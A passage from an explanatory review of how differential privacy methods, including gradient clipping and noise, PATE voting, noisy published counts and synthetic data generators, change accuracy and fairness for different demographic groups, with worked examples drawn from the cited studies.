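Here g is the average gradient over all the data and ḡ is the same average after clipping. The noise term is the earlier formula with s = ησC/L, where L is the batch size and s is the standard deviation of the noise added to each parameter in one round. The original version leaves out L. This split assumes only that the loss is twice differentiable and that each step is small enough for a second-order expansion to be accurate.

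The product g_a·(g − ḡ) measures how much of the group's progress clipping removes. In the invented batch, the average gradient is 0.76 in the majority's direction and 0.25 in the minority's. Clipping does not change the majority component but reduces the minority component to 0.05, so the product is zero for the majority and 5 × 0.20 = 1 for the minority. To first order, an unclipped round would lower the minority's loss by 1.25η, while the clipped round lowers it by only 0.25η.

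A small group contributes less to the average gradient, so training makes less progress for that group, but the noise term does not shrink with it. As the clipping bound C increases, the noise term overtakes the clipping term as the larger of the two.

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition that guarantees a larger clipping term for group a than for group b:

‖g_a‖ × (p_a − p_a²/2) ≥ (5/2)C + ‖g_b‖ × (1 + p_b + p_b²/2)

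where p_a and p_b are the groups' shares of the data. The proof assumes convex, smooth losses, a small learning rate and batches large enough that the length of the average gradient hardly varies between them. The condition links larger losses to longer gradients, but it is far stricter than it needs to be for small groups. In the invented batch, the minority's gradients would have to be about 91 long to satisfy it. They are only 5 long, and clipping already removes four fifths of the minority's progress and none of the majority's.

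In one set of experiments, gradient length mattered more than group size. Large feature values can make gradients long. In logistic regression, an example's gradient is its prediction error multiplied by its features, so people with extreme values tend to produce long gradients. A fairly large group can therefore lose a lot to clipping if its members' records contain unusually large numbers.

### When clipping turns the update

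Clipping can change the length and direction of an update. In the invented batch, clipping shortens the total only from 80 to 76, but the angle between the total and the majority's direction falls from 18 degrees to 4.

Esipova and colleagues argue that the change of direction, which they call gradient misalignment, causes most of the disparity between groups. A developer can make up for a short step by raising the learning rate, but a step in the wrong direction may lead to a different model. The error builds up if clipping keeps turning the update away from the same group. Errors from noise tend to cancel because noise is equally likely to push the update in any direction.

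They tested this by training two digit classifiers without noise, again with very few 8s in the training data. One classifier's updates had the length that clipping would produce but kept their unclipped direction. The other's had the direction that clipping would produce but kept their unclipped length.

| Error from clipping | Accuracy on 2s | Accuracy on 8s |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 99.0% | 93.5% |
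| Direction only | 96.8% | 84.1% |

The wrong direction did more harm, especially to the 8s. It is harder to tell how much it lowered accuracy compared with no clipping. An ordinary model elsewhere in the same paper scored 84.3% on 8s, about the same as the direction-only model, so the two experiments probably used different settings.

Esipova and colleagues also split the clipping term above into a length part and a direction part. The split requires only a twice-differentiable loss, but to compare two groups they also assume that the loss is convex and the learning rate is small. They prove that the direction part is larger for group a than for group b if clipping turns the update sufficiently further away from group a's gradient than from group b's. Long gradients make this difference worse, but they create almost no difference in the direction part if clipping does not turn the update.

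This condition is more informative than the earlier one. On census data, clipping harmed one sex more than the other, but the bound from Tran and colleagues did not detect the difference because it was negative in every round. The new bound stayed close to the true gap in the direction part.

These calculations describe single rounds of training, and Esipova and colleagues acknowledge that simply adding them up does not give the finished model's loss. They got more direct evidence by changing the training method. When they scaled the gradients in a batch by a common factor, which mostly preserves direction, the length errors grew but the gap between groups in harm from private training shrank. This is what we would expect if errors in direction matter more than errors in length.

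### A small neural network

Most neural networks have neither convex nor smooth losses. Many use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and the sudden change in slope at zero means the loss is not twice differentiable everywhere. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) avoids assuming convexity or smoothness by analysing a small ReLU network trained on artificial data.

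Each of their inputs has one patch containing a feature that identifies the class and another containing only random noise. Each of the two classes has a common feature and a rare one, which gives four groups. The strength of a group's feature is the length of its vector, ‖u‖. The feature-to-noise ratio is this strength divided by the standard deviation of the privacy noise.

Xu and Chen proved an upper limit on each group's loss on new data. One part of it fades as training continues, and another shrinks as the dataset grows. The part caused by privacy noise is, up to a constant,

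m / (share of the data × clipping factor × feature-to-noise ratio)

where m is the number of units for each class. The clipping factor is C divided by a rough estimate of how large the group's inputs are, so it is smaller for groups with longer gradients. From this formula they identify three sources of unequal loss: differences in feature strength, gradient clipping and data imbalance.

A stronger feature is easier to pick out from the noise, but it also lengthens the gradient and so causes more clipping, which partly offsets the benefit. In one of the paper's experiments, the strongest group had a feature of length 4 and made up 44% of the data, while the weakest had a feature of length 0.5 and made up 11%. With these values, the formula gives a privacy term about 13 times larger for the weakest group than for the strongest. A factor of four comes from the weakest group's smaller share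 of the data, and the rest comes from its weaker feature, after allowing for clipping.

The trained network's loss generally rose with the noise, and the gaps between groups grew. The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a feature's strength from that of its frequency, because the strongest feature was also the most common and the weakest was also the rarest.

To show that weak groups do badly, Xu and Chen also proved a lower limit on the expected loss, since the actual loss could be far below the upper limit. The lower limit contains a privacy term that grows as a group's share or feature-to-noise ratio falls. They also found that for a fixed ε, the privacy error in the upper limit grows with the square root of the number of rounds, because more rounds require more noise in each. This fits the earlier finding that longer training did not fix the poor results on the 8s.

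The proofs assume other conditions in place of convexity. The features must be at right angles to each other and to the random patch. Each feature must be much stronger than the patch noise, which must be at least as large as the privacy noise. Batches must contain a fixed share of the dataset, the learning rate must be small, and the loss on any example must never reach zero. Xu and Chen note that larger networks may learn in more complicated ways.

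Xu and Chen's tests on real images are less conclusive. At ε = 3, the handwritten digits that the private model misclassified were more often badly written, as the theory predicts, but ordinary models also make more errors on bad handwriting. They also added borders to the images and shrank them back to their original size, so that the object filled less of the picture. With 75% padding, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% on digits and from 58% to 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Xu and Chen treat the padding as lowering the feature-to-noise ratio. But shrinking an object also removes detail, which could lower accuracy even without privacy noise.

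### Rare examples and memorisation

All these explanations depend on how developers add noise or clip gradients, but Feldman's long-tail argument applies to any differentially private method. Feldman argues that accurate learning often requires memorising rare examples, which differential privacy limits by preventing any one record from changing the model's answers very much.

The limit has a simple form. Suppose that the best possible guess at a rare example's label, based on all the other data, is right with probability p. After training on the example, a private model predicts the label correctly with probability at most

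e^ε × p + δ

With ten equally likely classes, p is 0.1. Ignoring δ, the model can classify the example correctly at most 11% of the time at ε = 0.1 and 27% at ε = 1, even though it was trained on that example. Above ε = 2.3, the limit exceeds 100% and has no effect.

The limit also weakens quickly with more examples from the same subpopulation, because ε is multiplied by their number. At ε = 0.5, the limit is 16% for one example and 74% for four, and with five there is no limit. The theorem is therefore strongest for very rare kinds of people and strict privacy. Many of the experiments on accuracy gaps used an ε between 3 and 10, where the theorem may not constrain the model at all. In practice, DP-SGD may still memorise much less than the theorem allows. Feldman cites an earlier comparison in which the examples that private models got wrong were mostly outliers or atypical.

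Feldman then calculated how limiting memorisation would affect different groups. Each group consists of many subpopulations, a few common and most rare, and the task has ten classes. The last column gives the extra error when training on an example can raise the algorithm's chance of predicting its label by at most 50 percentage points. In this setting, differential privacy for labels at ε of about 1.8 adds the same error.

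| Group | Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest achievable error | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| Small | 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| Large but more varied | 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

With private training, the small group loses more than twice as much accuracy as the large one. The more varied group also loses more than twice as much as the less varied one, although both have the same number of examples. A minority group could therefore lose more accuracy than a majority group with the same number of examples if its members differ more from one another.

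These figures are based on the assumption that the label of one subpopulation gives no information about any other, but real groups usually have more in common. A model that learns to recognise pneumonia in younger patients has probably learned something useful about older ones, so not memorising rare cases should do less harm than the table shows.

Some evidence suggests that memorisation helps on real data. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found that image classifiers memorise outliers and mislabelled pictures, but also examples that markedly improve accuracy on similar-looking test images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features. However, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*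 warns that memorising can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong.

If the long-tail argument holds for a dataset, better clipping can remove only part of the unequal loss in accuracy. The privacy guarantee causes the rest, and reducing that remaining loss would require more examples of the rare groups, outside information about them, or a larger ε.

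## When does the accuracy penalty shrink, disappear or reverse?

The smaller group does not always lose the most accuracy. In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, logistic regressions predicted income from US census records (the Adult dataset) and Dutch census records. DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for men than for women in both, although men were the larger group in Adult and about half of the Dutch records.

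| Dataset | Men | Women | Men's accuracy, without and with privacy | Women's accuracy, without and with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (ε = 3.1) | 30,527 | 14,695 | 76.1% → 68.7% | 91.2% → 88.4% |
| Dutch (ε = 2.66) | 30,273 | 30,147 | 80.1% → 64.8% | 77.4% → 72.8% |
| Dutch, fewer women (ε = 3.29) | 30,000 | 10,000 | 83.4% → 74.8% | 70.6% → 46.6% |

On Adult, men already had the lower accuracy, so the result still fits the pattern of "the poor become poorer". The full Dutch data do not fit that pattern. Women started 2.7 points behind men, but men lost 15.3 points and women lost 4.7, so men ended 8 points behind. When the data included only 10,000 women, women lost 24 points and men lost 8.6.

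The private model probably learned very little from the Adult dataset, which may explain the result there. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reports that 88% of the women and 69% of the men in the dataset have low incomes. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would therefore be right for those same percentages of women and men, and the private model's accuracy was almost exactly that. The ordinary model was more accurate than that baseline by about 7 percentage points for men and 3 for women, and adding privacy removed roughly all of this gain for each group.

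The paper that reports the census experiments attributes the losses to gradient length. At the end of private training on Adult, the average gradient length was 0.41 for men and 0.12 for women. On the Dutch data with fewer women, it was 0.52 for women and 0.11 for men. Each time, the group with longer gradients lost more, as expected if clipping causes the loss. But a group also has long gradients when the model fits it badly, so the long gradients could be partly a result of the loss. At the end of ordinary training on Adult, women had slightly longer gradients than men (0.11 against 0.08), so a developer who checked that model would have wrongly expected women to lose more.

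### The tuning dispute

De Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, argued that earlier studies had chosen settings such as the learning rate and number of layers for ordinary training and reused them for DP-SGD, which needs different ones. Those studies therefore compared well-tuned ordinary models with private models that were less accurate than they could have been.

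To test this, they tuned the settings for ordinary and private training separately. They used five datasets: Adult, newer US census records on income and on employment, law school records, and COMPAS, which records whether people with criminal convictions were arrested again. They kept the small groups formed by combining race and sex, which earlier studies had often dropped. They also measured demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity, which requires positive predictions to be correct equally often in every group. After tuning, the differences between groups in the private model were typically smaller than in the ordinary model, or negligible.

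Demelius and colleagues tested those results for statistical significance. In seven of 20 comparisons (four measures on five datasets), the untuned private model was significantly less equal than the ordinary one. Tuning removed the harm in five of the seven, but four of those were on the newer income data. It did not improve the AUROC gap on Adult. The original results therefore support the claim that tuning can remove the effect, but mostly on one dataset.

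They then ran their own experiments on six datasets at ε = 5, using the same budget for tuned and untuned private models. They chose settings for overall performance, without looking at the gap between groups. This table gives the results for five of the datasets. On the sixth, the law school records, untuned private training did not significantly widen the accuracy gap between men and women.

| Dataset and groups | Overall accuracy: ordinary, private untuned, private tuned | Accuracy gap in points: ordinary, private untuned, private tuned |
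|---|---|---|
| Adult, men and women | 85.6%, 84.9%, 85.3% | 11.3, 12.0, 11.8 |
| COMPAS, men and women | 65.3%, 54.6%, 64.8% | 4.9, 11.5, 2.7 |
| Employment, with and without vision difficulties | 83.3%, 83.2%, 83.3% | 0.8, 0.5, 0.7 |
| Celebrity faces, with and without glasses | 96.1%, 93.8%, 94.4% | 5.4, 9.1, 9.3 |
| Digits, 2s and rare 8s | 97.8%, 89.8%, 91.9% | 8.8, 33.4, 36.3 |

Untuned private training significantly widened the accuracy gap on four of the six datasets. Tuning raised overall accuracy on all six, but it eliminated the widening only on COMPAS. It reduced the widening slightly on Adult and not at all on the face and digit datasets.

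The untuned private model performed worse on COMPAS than on the other datasets. About 52% of the people in the data were not arrested again, so its accuracy of 54.6% was little better than predicting that nobody would be. In at least some runs, the model predicted just that. Women were arrested again less often than men, so this prediction was right more often for women, creating a gap even though the model had learned almost nothing about either sex. After tuning, the model worked and this gap went away. On the faces and digits, the untuned private model already worked fairly well. The remaining gap there probably has more to do with rarity, since only 7% of the faces wore glasses and the team had removed about 90% of the 8s.

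De Oliveira and colleagues were therefore right that poor settings can create or exaggerate a gap, but tuning does not reliably remove it. Demelius and colleagues still recommend tuning private models directly, because settings taken from ordinary training gave much less predictable gaps. They found little room to improve by tuning for accuracy and equality together, since the most accurate private models already had similar gaps. A variant of DP-SGD designed to narrow the gap was not reliably better either.

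A few of the differences may be due to chance, because each comparison uses five training runs per model and the team ran dozens of significance tests without correcting for their number. The stated ε of 5 also covers only a single training run, leaving out the search over up to 384 combinations of settings, which used private data too. Methods for including the search in the privacy guarantee exist but are still immature. Demelius and colleagues cite tests in which the search leaked very little extra information in practice, but such tests give weaker assurance than a proof.

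### A limit on how far privacy can move a gap

Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, proved an upper limit on how much differential privacy can change the fairness of simpler models, such as logistic regression with a weight penalty. Their proof uses the confidence margin, which is the model's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. The margin is positive when the prediction is right and close to zero when the two scores are nearly equal.

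Noise in the parameters changes whether a prediction is right only if it pushes the margin across zero. Suppose the noise changes every margin by at most 0.2. If 5% of group A and 20% of group B have margins within 0.2 of zero, then A's accuracy can change by at most 5 points and B's by at most 20. The general version is

change in a group's accuracy ≤ average of (L / |margin|) × distance between the two models

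The average is over the people in the group, and L is the maximum rate at which a person's margin can change with the parameters. A group with many borderline cases has a larger average and so a looser limit.

The second step limits the distance between the models. For output perturbation, with probability at least 1 − ζ,

distance ≤ Λ × √(32 p ln(1.25/δ) ln(2/ζ)) / (μ n ε)

Here p is the number of parameters, n is the number of training records, Λ is the steepest slope of the loss, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Doubling either n or ε halves the limit. The limit for DP-SGD shrinks at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors. Demographic parity (with two labels), equalised odds and the accuracy gap can be calculated from accuracies within groups, so the same argument covers them with different constants.

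This is slower than the rate in Tran and colleagues' formula, where doubling the data cuts the gap to a quarter. Their formula gives the average rise in loss over many draws of the noise, which depends on the square of the distance. Mangold and colleagues bound the change in accuracy for almost any single draw, and their bound depends on the distance itself.

Researchers calculated upper limits on how much privacy at ε = 1 could change the average difference between a group's accuracy and overall accuracy. The limits, which hold with 99% probability, were 9.75 percentage points for 182,339 celebrity faces, each described by a few dozen features, and 0.26 points for about 1.5 million US census records. A developer with the larger dataset could therefore rule out a serious penalty without training a non-private model for comparison.

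The limit is too loose to be useful for smaller datasets. Mangold and colleagues found that at ε = 1 it was meaningful only with at least 100,000 records. If the limit for the face data grew in inverse proportion to the number of records, it would be nearly 90 points with 20,000 records, which rules out almost nothing. When the researchers trained 100 private models at each setting, the actual changes followed the same trend but were much smaller, so a loose limit is not evidence of harm.

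The limit on the distance between the private and ordinary models requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have. The first step applies to any two models, but nobody has a tight limit on how far private training moves a neural network. The figures above describe accuracy on a fixed set of records, and extending them to the wider population adds an error term that is larger for small groups. A private model that stays close to an unfair ordinary model will be about as unfair.

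### When noise narrows the gap

Mangold and colleagues' result limits the size of the change but does not predict its direction. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (Nichani, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies the direction using Chernoff information, a measure of how easily a classifier can tell two classes apart. If a group's Chernoff information is C, the best possible classifier for that group has an error rate of at most e^(−C), which is 37% when C is 1 and about 1% when C is 4.5. The paper compares C between two groups before and after adding noise to the input data.

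For data with a normal distribution, the formula is

C = d² / (8(σ² + η²))

where d is the distance between the averages of the two classes, σ² is the natural variance within each class, and η² is the variance of the noise. The table applies the formula to their three examples, first without noise and then with noise of variance 1.

| Example | C for the first group | C for the second group | Difference |
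|---|---|---|---|
| Gap widens | 5.8 → 4.9 | 4.5 → 1.0 | 1.3 → 3.9 |
| Gap nearly closes | 0.42 → 0.38 | 11.5 → 0.7 | 11.1 → 0.3 |
| Gap narrows slowly | 5.2 → 2.2 | 0.35 → 0.09 | 4.9 → 2.1 |

In the first two examples, the second group's classes are close together but tightly clustered, with natural variances of 0.3 and 0.06. Noise of variance 1 swamps such small differences but barely affects the first group, whose natural variance is 5.9 in one example and 9 in the other. The second group therefore loses more accuracy in both. This widens the gap in the first example, where the second group was already harder to classify, and narrows it in the second, where that group was much easier to classify. In the third example, the first group started with much higher accuracy, so it had more to lose.

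Nichani and colleagues call the second case free fairness because some noise could narrow the gap at the same overall accuracy. But noise lowers C for both groups in every example. The gap narrows because the better-served group loses its advantage, not because predictions become easier for the other group.

They also estimated C for real data. On six numerical features from the Adult dataset, noise hardly changed the difference between men and women. For handwritten digits, one group's task was to tell 3s from 4s and the other's was to tell 7s from 9s. The difference between the groups shrank steadily as they added noise.

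These results cover only part of what happens in DP-SGD, because the noise goes into the data instead of the gradients and nothing is clipped. The theory also gives each group its own ideal classifier, so having few records does not put a small group at a disadvantage. It isolates the effect of difficulty and shows that a harder task does not always mean a larger loss of accuracy. *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness* (2023) makes a related claim in its title about local differential privacy, in which people add noise to their own records before handing them over.

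### Pretraining on public data

A model that has already learned general features from public images has less to learn from the private ones. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* pretrained a network on 14 million everyday images, then trained it further on chest X-rays with DP-SGD. On CheXpert, a US dataset of 224,000 X-rays, AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100) fell only from 90.0 to 89.2 at ε = 8, and to 86.3 at ε = 1. On MIMIC-CXR, which has 377,000 X-rays, it fell from 81.1 to 79.5 at ε = 8 and to 76.4 at ε = 1.

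They then compared subgroups defined by age, sex and race in MIMIC-CXR, averaging over 20 training runs. Some gaps were larger with private training and some were smaller, but the average difference was close to zero for both large and small subgroups. Results varied more for small subgroups, and they warn that a group may need a minimum size before private training works as well for it as ordinary training does.

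It is less clear that pretraining was the reason, because the same researchers found no systematic widening in models they trained from scratch on smaller datasets. They suggest that earlier studies found large gaps because their private models were much less accurate than ordinary ones. Pretraining and tuning both help to avoid that loss of accuracy.

Pretraining has not always removed the gap. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's face classifier started from a pretrained network, but its gap still widened. The age gap also widened slightly in the models that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues pretrained on other chest X-rays. A small average loss can include a large loss for a small group. If a group makes up 2% of patients, its accuracy could fall by 35 points while overall accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

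The privacy guarantee does not cover the pretraining data, so a developer who pretrains on sensitive images scraped from the web moves some of the privacy risk to other people.

### Which conditions predict a penalty?

Severe imbalance is the most useful warning sign of unequal accuracy loss. The clearest evidence comes from the Dutch data, where removing women from the dataset changed which sex lost more accuracy. But imbalance alone is not enough to widen the accuracy gap. Private training did not widen it for people with vision difficulties, who made up only 2% of the employment records. A rare group is probably at greater risk when the model has to learn something different to classify it correctly, as with the 8s.

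Even when groups are the same size, how hard their examples are to classify can affect how much accuracy each group loses. Confidence margins are a better measure of this difficulty than past accuracy, since a group can have low accuracy without many borderline cases. A developer can check the margins in an ordinary model before training a private one, although publishing the results would reveal something about the data.

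Demelius and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even loose privacy guarantees (high ε) widened the accuracy gap, while very strict ones (low ε) could narrow it because the predictions became more random. It therefore helps to compare a private model's accuracy with that of always predicting the most common answer. If the private model barely beats this baseline, better settings or pretraining may change the gap completely, but if it performs well and the gap remains, tuning is less likely to help.

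Whether privacy widens the gap between groups can depend on the metric, even on the same dataset. In the employment records, the accuracy gap between people with and without vision difficulties was under one point with or without privacy. With privacy, however, the AUROC gap grew from 3.5 to 4.5 points, and the larger of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates grew from 42 to 48 points. On Adult, the accuracy gap widened but the AUROC gap did not.

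## What happens when noise is added to a model's answers or to published statistics?

Developers can add noise after training instead of during it. Adding noise to a model's finished parameters does most harm to groups whose loss function is sharply curved, but developers can also add noise to confidence scores, the votes of several models, or published counts. Noise on confidence scores need not change any prediction, so it can protect people without reducing accuracy for any group. Noise on votes or counts does change results, sometimes in the smaller group's favour.

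### Confidence scores

A classifier usually gives each possible label a confidence score and predicts the label with the highest one. An overfitted model tends to be more confident about its training records than about new ones, so an attacker can train a second classifier to tell the two apart from the scores. Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019), in *MemGuard*, turned a known weakness of classifiers against the attacker: small, carefully chosen changes to the input can lead a classifier to the wrong answer. Their defence works as follows:

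1. The developer trains a membership classifier of their own, since they do not know which one the attacker will use.
2. For each query, an algorithm looks for a small change to the scores that brings this classifier's answer close to a coin toss. The scores must still add up to one, and the predicted label must keep the highest score.
3. The system applies the change with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a set budget.

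Suppose a model gives scores of 0.97 and 0.03, and the algorithm finds that 0.80 and 0.20 would hide whether the record was in the training data. The two scores change by 0.34 in total, so with a budget of 0.17 the system can make this change at most half the time. The defence works only if the changes that fool the developer's classifier also fool the attacker's. In tests on three datasets, attacks became less accurate as Jia and colleagues raised the budget.

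The noise changes no predicted labels, so each group's accuracy and the gap between groups stay the same. But the scores become less informative, which matters to a doctor who would treat a 97% risk differently from an 80% one. This distortion could be larger for groups whose training records stand out more.

The effect on the leakage gap is less clear. Zhong and colleagues compared defences by group, but the three they tested (differential privacy, weight penalties and dropout) all act during training. MemGuard does not change the gap for the simple attack that Yeom and colleagues analysed, because that attack ignores the scores and depends only on whether each prediction is right, which MemGuard leaves unchanged. If the model is 20 points more accurate on training data than on new data for one group and 5 points for another, the attack's leakage gap is 15 points with or without the defence.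 A test that used only attacks on the scores would not measure this gap.

### Noisy votes

PATE protects the training data by keeping it away from the model that the developer releases, called the student. Each teacher model trains on a separate part of the private records. The teachers then vote on labels for a set of public, unlabelled examples. The developer adds noise to the vote counts, and the student learns from the label with the highest noisy count for each example. One person's record can affect only one teacher, and so only one vote per example.

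Noise rarely changes a landslide but often changes a close result. Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models*, proved that when all k teachers agree, the noise changes the winning label with probability

1 − Φ(k / (√2 σ))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each count and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With two labels, replacing k with the winning margin extends the formula to split votes. The table uses 150 teachers and σ = 50, as in one of their experiments.

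| Votes | Winning margin | Chance that noise changes the label |
|---|---|---|
| 150 to 0 | 150 | 2% |
| 120 to 30 | 90 | 10% |
| 90 to 60 | 30 | 34% |

If the teachers usually agree about one group but often split 90 to 60 on another, noise changes far more of the labels the student learns from for the second group. Some of these changes may correct a narrow majority's mistake, but where the majority is usually right, they introduce more errors than they correct.

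Some altered labels also affect the student more than others. For a student that uses logistic regression, Tran and Fioretto proved that

expected change in the student's parameters ≤ (1 / (mλ)) × Σ pₓ‖x‖

where m is the number of public examples, λ is the strength of the weight penalty, pₓ is the chance that noise changes an example's label, and ‖x‖ is the length of its features. Examples with borderline votes and large feature values therefore add most to the limit. A stronger weight penalty lowers it but can reduce accuracy. The proof assumes a convex loss, but the same pattern appeared when they trained neural networks on tabular data and photographs of faces.

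More teachers make the noise smaller relative to the votes. At σ = 50, the chance of altering a unanimous label falls from 24% with 50 teachers to 2% with 150. But each teacher then learns from fewer records, which is a problem for rare groups. Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021), in *DP-SGD vs PATE*, tried between 1 and 250 teachers on images of digits, again making 8s rare, and found that ten worked best. With 250 teachers on handwritten digits, accuracy on the 8s was close to zero, because there were only 500 images of 8s, or two per teacher. On SVHN, a set of photographed digits, accuracy on the 8s was already close to zero with 100 teachers.

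Uniyal and colleagues also compared PATE with DP-SGD at the same ε. On handwritten digits, PATE was at least about twice as accurate on the 8s. They suggest this is because the teachers train without noise, which preserves the signal from rare examples until the vote. On SVHN, both methods averaged below 5% accuracy on the 8s, worse than guessing among ten digits, so that result is weak evidence about which method is better for rare classes.

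PATE had an advantage in the comparison because it also learns from public examples, which DP-SGD does not use. A hospital that cannot release any patient notes may have no suitable public data. However, the main comparison used 50 teachers, although PATE worked best with ten. The groups were digits rather than people, so it is uncertain how much PATE would reduce a demographic minority's loss of accuracy.

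Tran and Fioretto propose giving the student model each label's noisy share of the votes instead of only the winning label. A vote of 76 to 74 becomes shares of roughly 51% and 49% before noise, and a small amount of noise changes those shares slightly instead of reversing the label. On credit card records and face images, this narrowed the difference in harm between groups with no apparent loss of accuracy. The method does not require knowing anyone's group, and by their analysis it uses no extra privacy budget.

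### Published counts

The standard way to publish a count with differential privacy is to add noise from a Laplace distribution. As Watson explains, the scale of that noise is 1/ε, because adding or removing one person changes the count by at most one. The size of the population makes no difference. At ε = 0.1 the noise averages 10 people in either direction, so a town of 10,000 and a village of 100 have errors of the same size:

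| | True count | Average error | Error as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Village | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The noise is as likely to raise a count as to lower it, so on average a place neither gains nor loses. That can change once someone corrects the numbers or uses them to make a decision.

Pujol, McKenna and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decision Making Using Privacy-Protected Data*, simulated such decisions with public data. One simulation divided US federal grants among school districts based on their number of disadvantaged children. A noisy count can be negative, and the simulation replaced negative counts with zero. This raises the average count in small districts, where noise is most likely to make the count negative. It also raises the total, so large districts receive a smaller share of the money. The table gives average funding in Michigan relative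 to what each district should have received.

| ε | Smallest districts | Largest districts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 times | 0.001% less |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 0.05% less |
| 0.001 | 500 times | 50% less |

The figures for the smallest districts look too high. Pujol and colleagues report that the smallest Michigan district has eight eligible students. At ε = 0.1, replacing negative counts with zero would raise that district's average count only to about 10.2. A tenfold increase would require a district with fewer than one eligible student. Replacing negative counts with zero does inflate the smallest districts' counts on average, though, and the effect was weaker in Florida, which has fewer districts and fewer very small ones.

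Small places did worse in the second simulation. US law requires some counties and towns to provide election materials in a minority language. The requirement applies if more than 10,000 of a place's voting-age citizens speak the language and have limited English, or if this group makes up more than 5% of all its voting-age citizens who speak the language. The group's illiteracy rate must also exceed the national average. Noise matters most for places near one of these thresholds, and small places tend to be nearer.

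Pujol and colleagues looked at 175 places that qualify for Spanish-language voting materials. At ε = 0.1, Maricopa County in Arizona, with over four million people, still qualified in every trial. Knox County in Texas, with fewer than 4,000, qualified in only 63% of trials, and its Spanish speakers would have lost the materials in the rest.

A method that reduces the average error can make outcomes worse for some places. An algorithm called DAWA groups places with similar counts, adds noise to each group's total and divides the result evenly among the places in the group. At ε = 0.01, its counts had 30% less error than those from ordinary Laplace noise, but a few qualifying places lost their entitlement in every trial because the algorithm had grouped them with places that did not qualify.

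Agencies can allow for the noise in both decisions, but doing so takes more resources. For voting materials, an agency can estimate the probability that a place qualifies and provide the materials even when that probability is fairly low. At ε = 1, this raised the lowest success rate among qualifying places from about 54% to 80%, but increased the number of places that received materials unnecessarily from 334 to 870. For school funding, guaranteeing with 95% probability that no district loses money required an 8% larger budget at ε = 0.1 and nearly six times the budget at ε = 0.001.

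Noise can also reduce an existing unfairness on average. When seats in the Indian parliament are divided among states, a state entitled to a fractional number of seats gains or loses from rounding. Noise can vary the direction of the rounding, so the average over many draws comes closer to the state's entitlement. But parliament uses only one draw, and in a simulation, the gap between the best- and worst-treated states in a single draw grew as the noise increased.

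### Synthetic data

An agency can also publish artificial records that resemble the real ones. It fits a statistical model to the real data with differential privacy, then draws the artificial records from that model. Anyone can analyse these records or train a classifier on them without using up more of the privacy budget.

Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, compared three such generators on census, hospital and other data. PrivBayes builds records from noisy tables of counts and, as in the school funding simulation, replaces negative counts with zero. It made minority groups larger than they should have been. PATE-GAN, which trains a neural network with noisy votes, made minority groups smaller. When women or men made up less than 10% of the census data, it produced hardly any records for the smaller group at most values of ε. DP-WGAN, which uses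 DP-SGD, had mixed effects.

Synthetic data can contain the right number of records for a group without those records being realistic. Classifiers trained on the synthetic data usually lost more accuracy on whichever sex had fewer records in the real data, whether the generator had made that group larger or smaller. When Ganev and colleagues divided people by age, sex and race together, nearly every subgroup lost accuracy, but there was no clear pattern of the worst-off subgroups losing the most. PATE-GAN also created a link between sex and the outcome at ε of 0.1 or less, even though the team had balanced the real data to remove any such link.

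The generators' ranking depends on the data. *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021) reports much smaller differences between classes for PATE-GAN than for DP-WGAN on an imbalanced set of digit images. This is a different paper from the one on classifiers with the same main title.

More recent experiments suggest that privacy noise is only part of the problem. In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic records from a US census survey with about ten times as many white people as Black people. The table covers AIM, one of the best current generators for tabular data. The first two columns of figures measure how much two-way tables, such as age by education, differ between the real and synthetic data. A value of 3 means that 3% of people would have to move to another cell for the two tables to match. The last two columns give the loss in AUROC,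 on a scale of 0 to 100, when a classifier is trained on synthetic instead of real data.

| Generator | Error, white men and women | Error, Black men and women | AUROC loss, white men and women | AUROC loss, Black men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no privacy | 3.2, 3.5 | 12.0, 11.2 | 0.7, 1.1 | 1.3, 1.5 |
| One model, ε = 1 | 2.9, 3.0 | 8.6, 8.8 | 1.2, 1.6 | 2.0, 1.9 |
| Separate models, no privacy | 1.6, 1.7 | 3.0, 3.2 | 0.7, 1.2 | 1.4, 0.8 |
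| Separate models, ε = 1 | 2.6, 2.8 | 8.1, 8.5 | 1.4, 1.6 | 2.6, 2.7 |

Synthetic records for Black people were less accurate even without privacy, a gap that noise cannot explain. The team wrote the non-private variant themselves, so comparing it with the private version does not isolate the effect of noise. Andrey and colleagues suggest that a single model tends to pick relationships between attributes that suit the majority. Training a separate model for each group removed most of that error without privacy. At ε = 1, separate models barely helped because each had fewer records to offset the noise, and classifiers lost more accuracy on Black people than with a single model.

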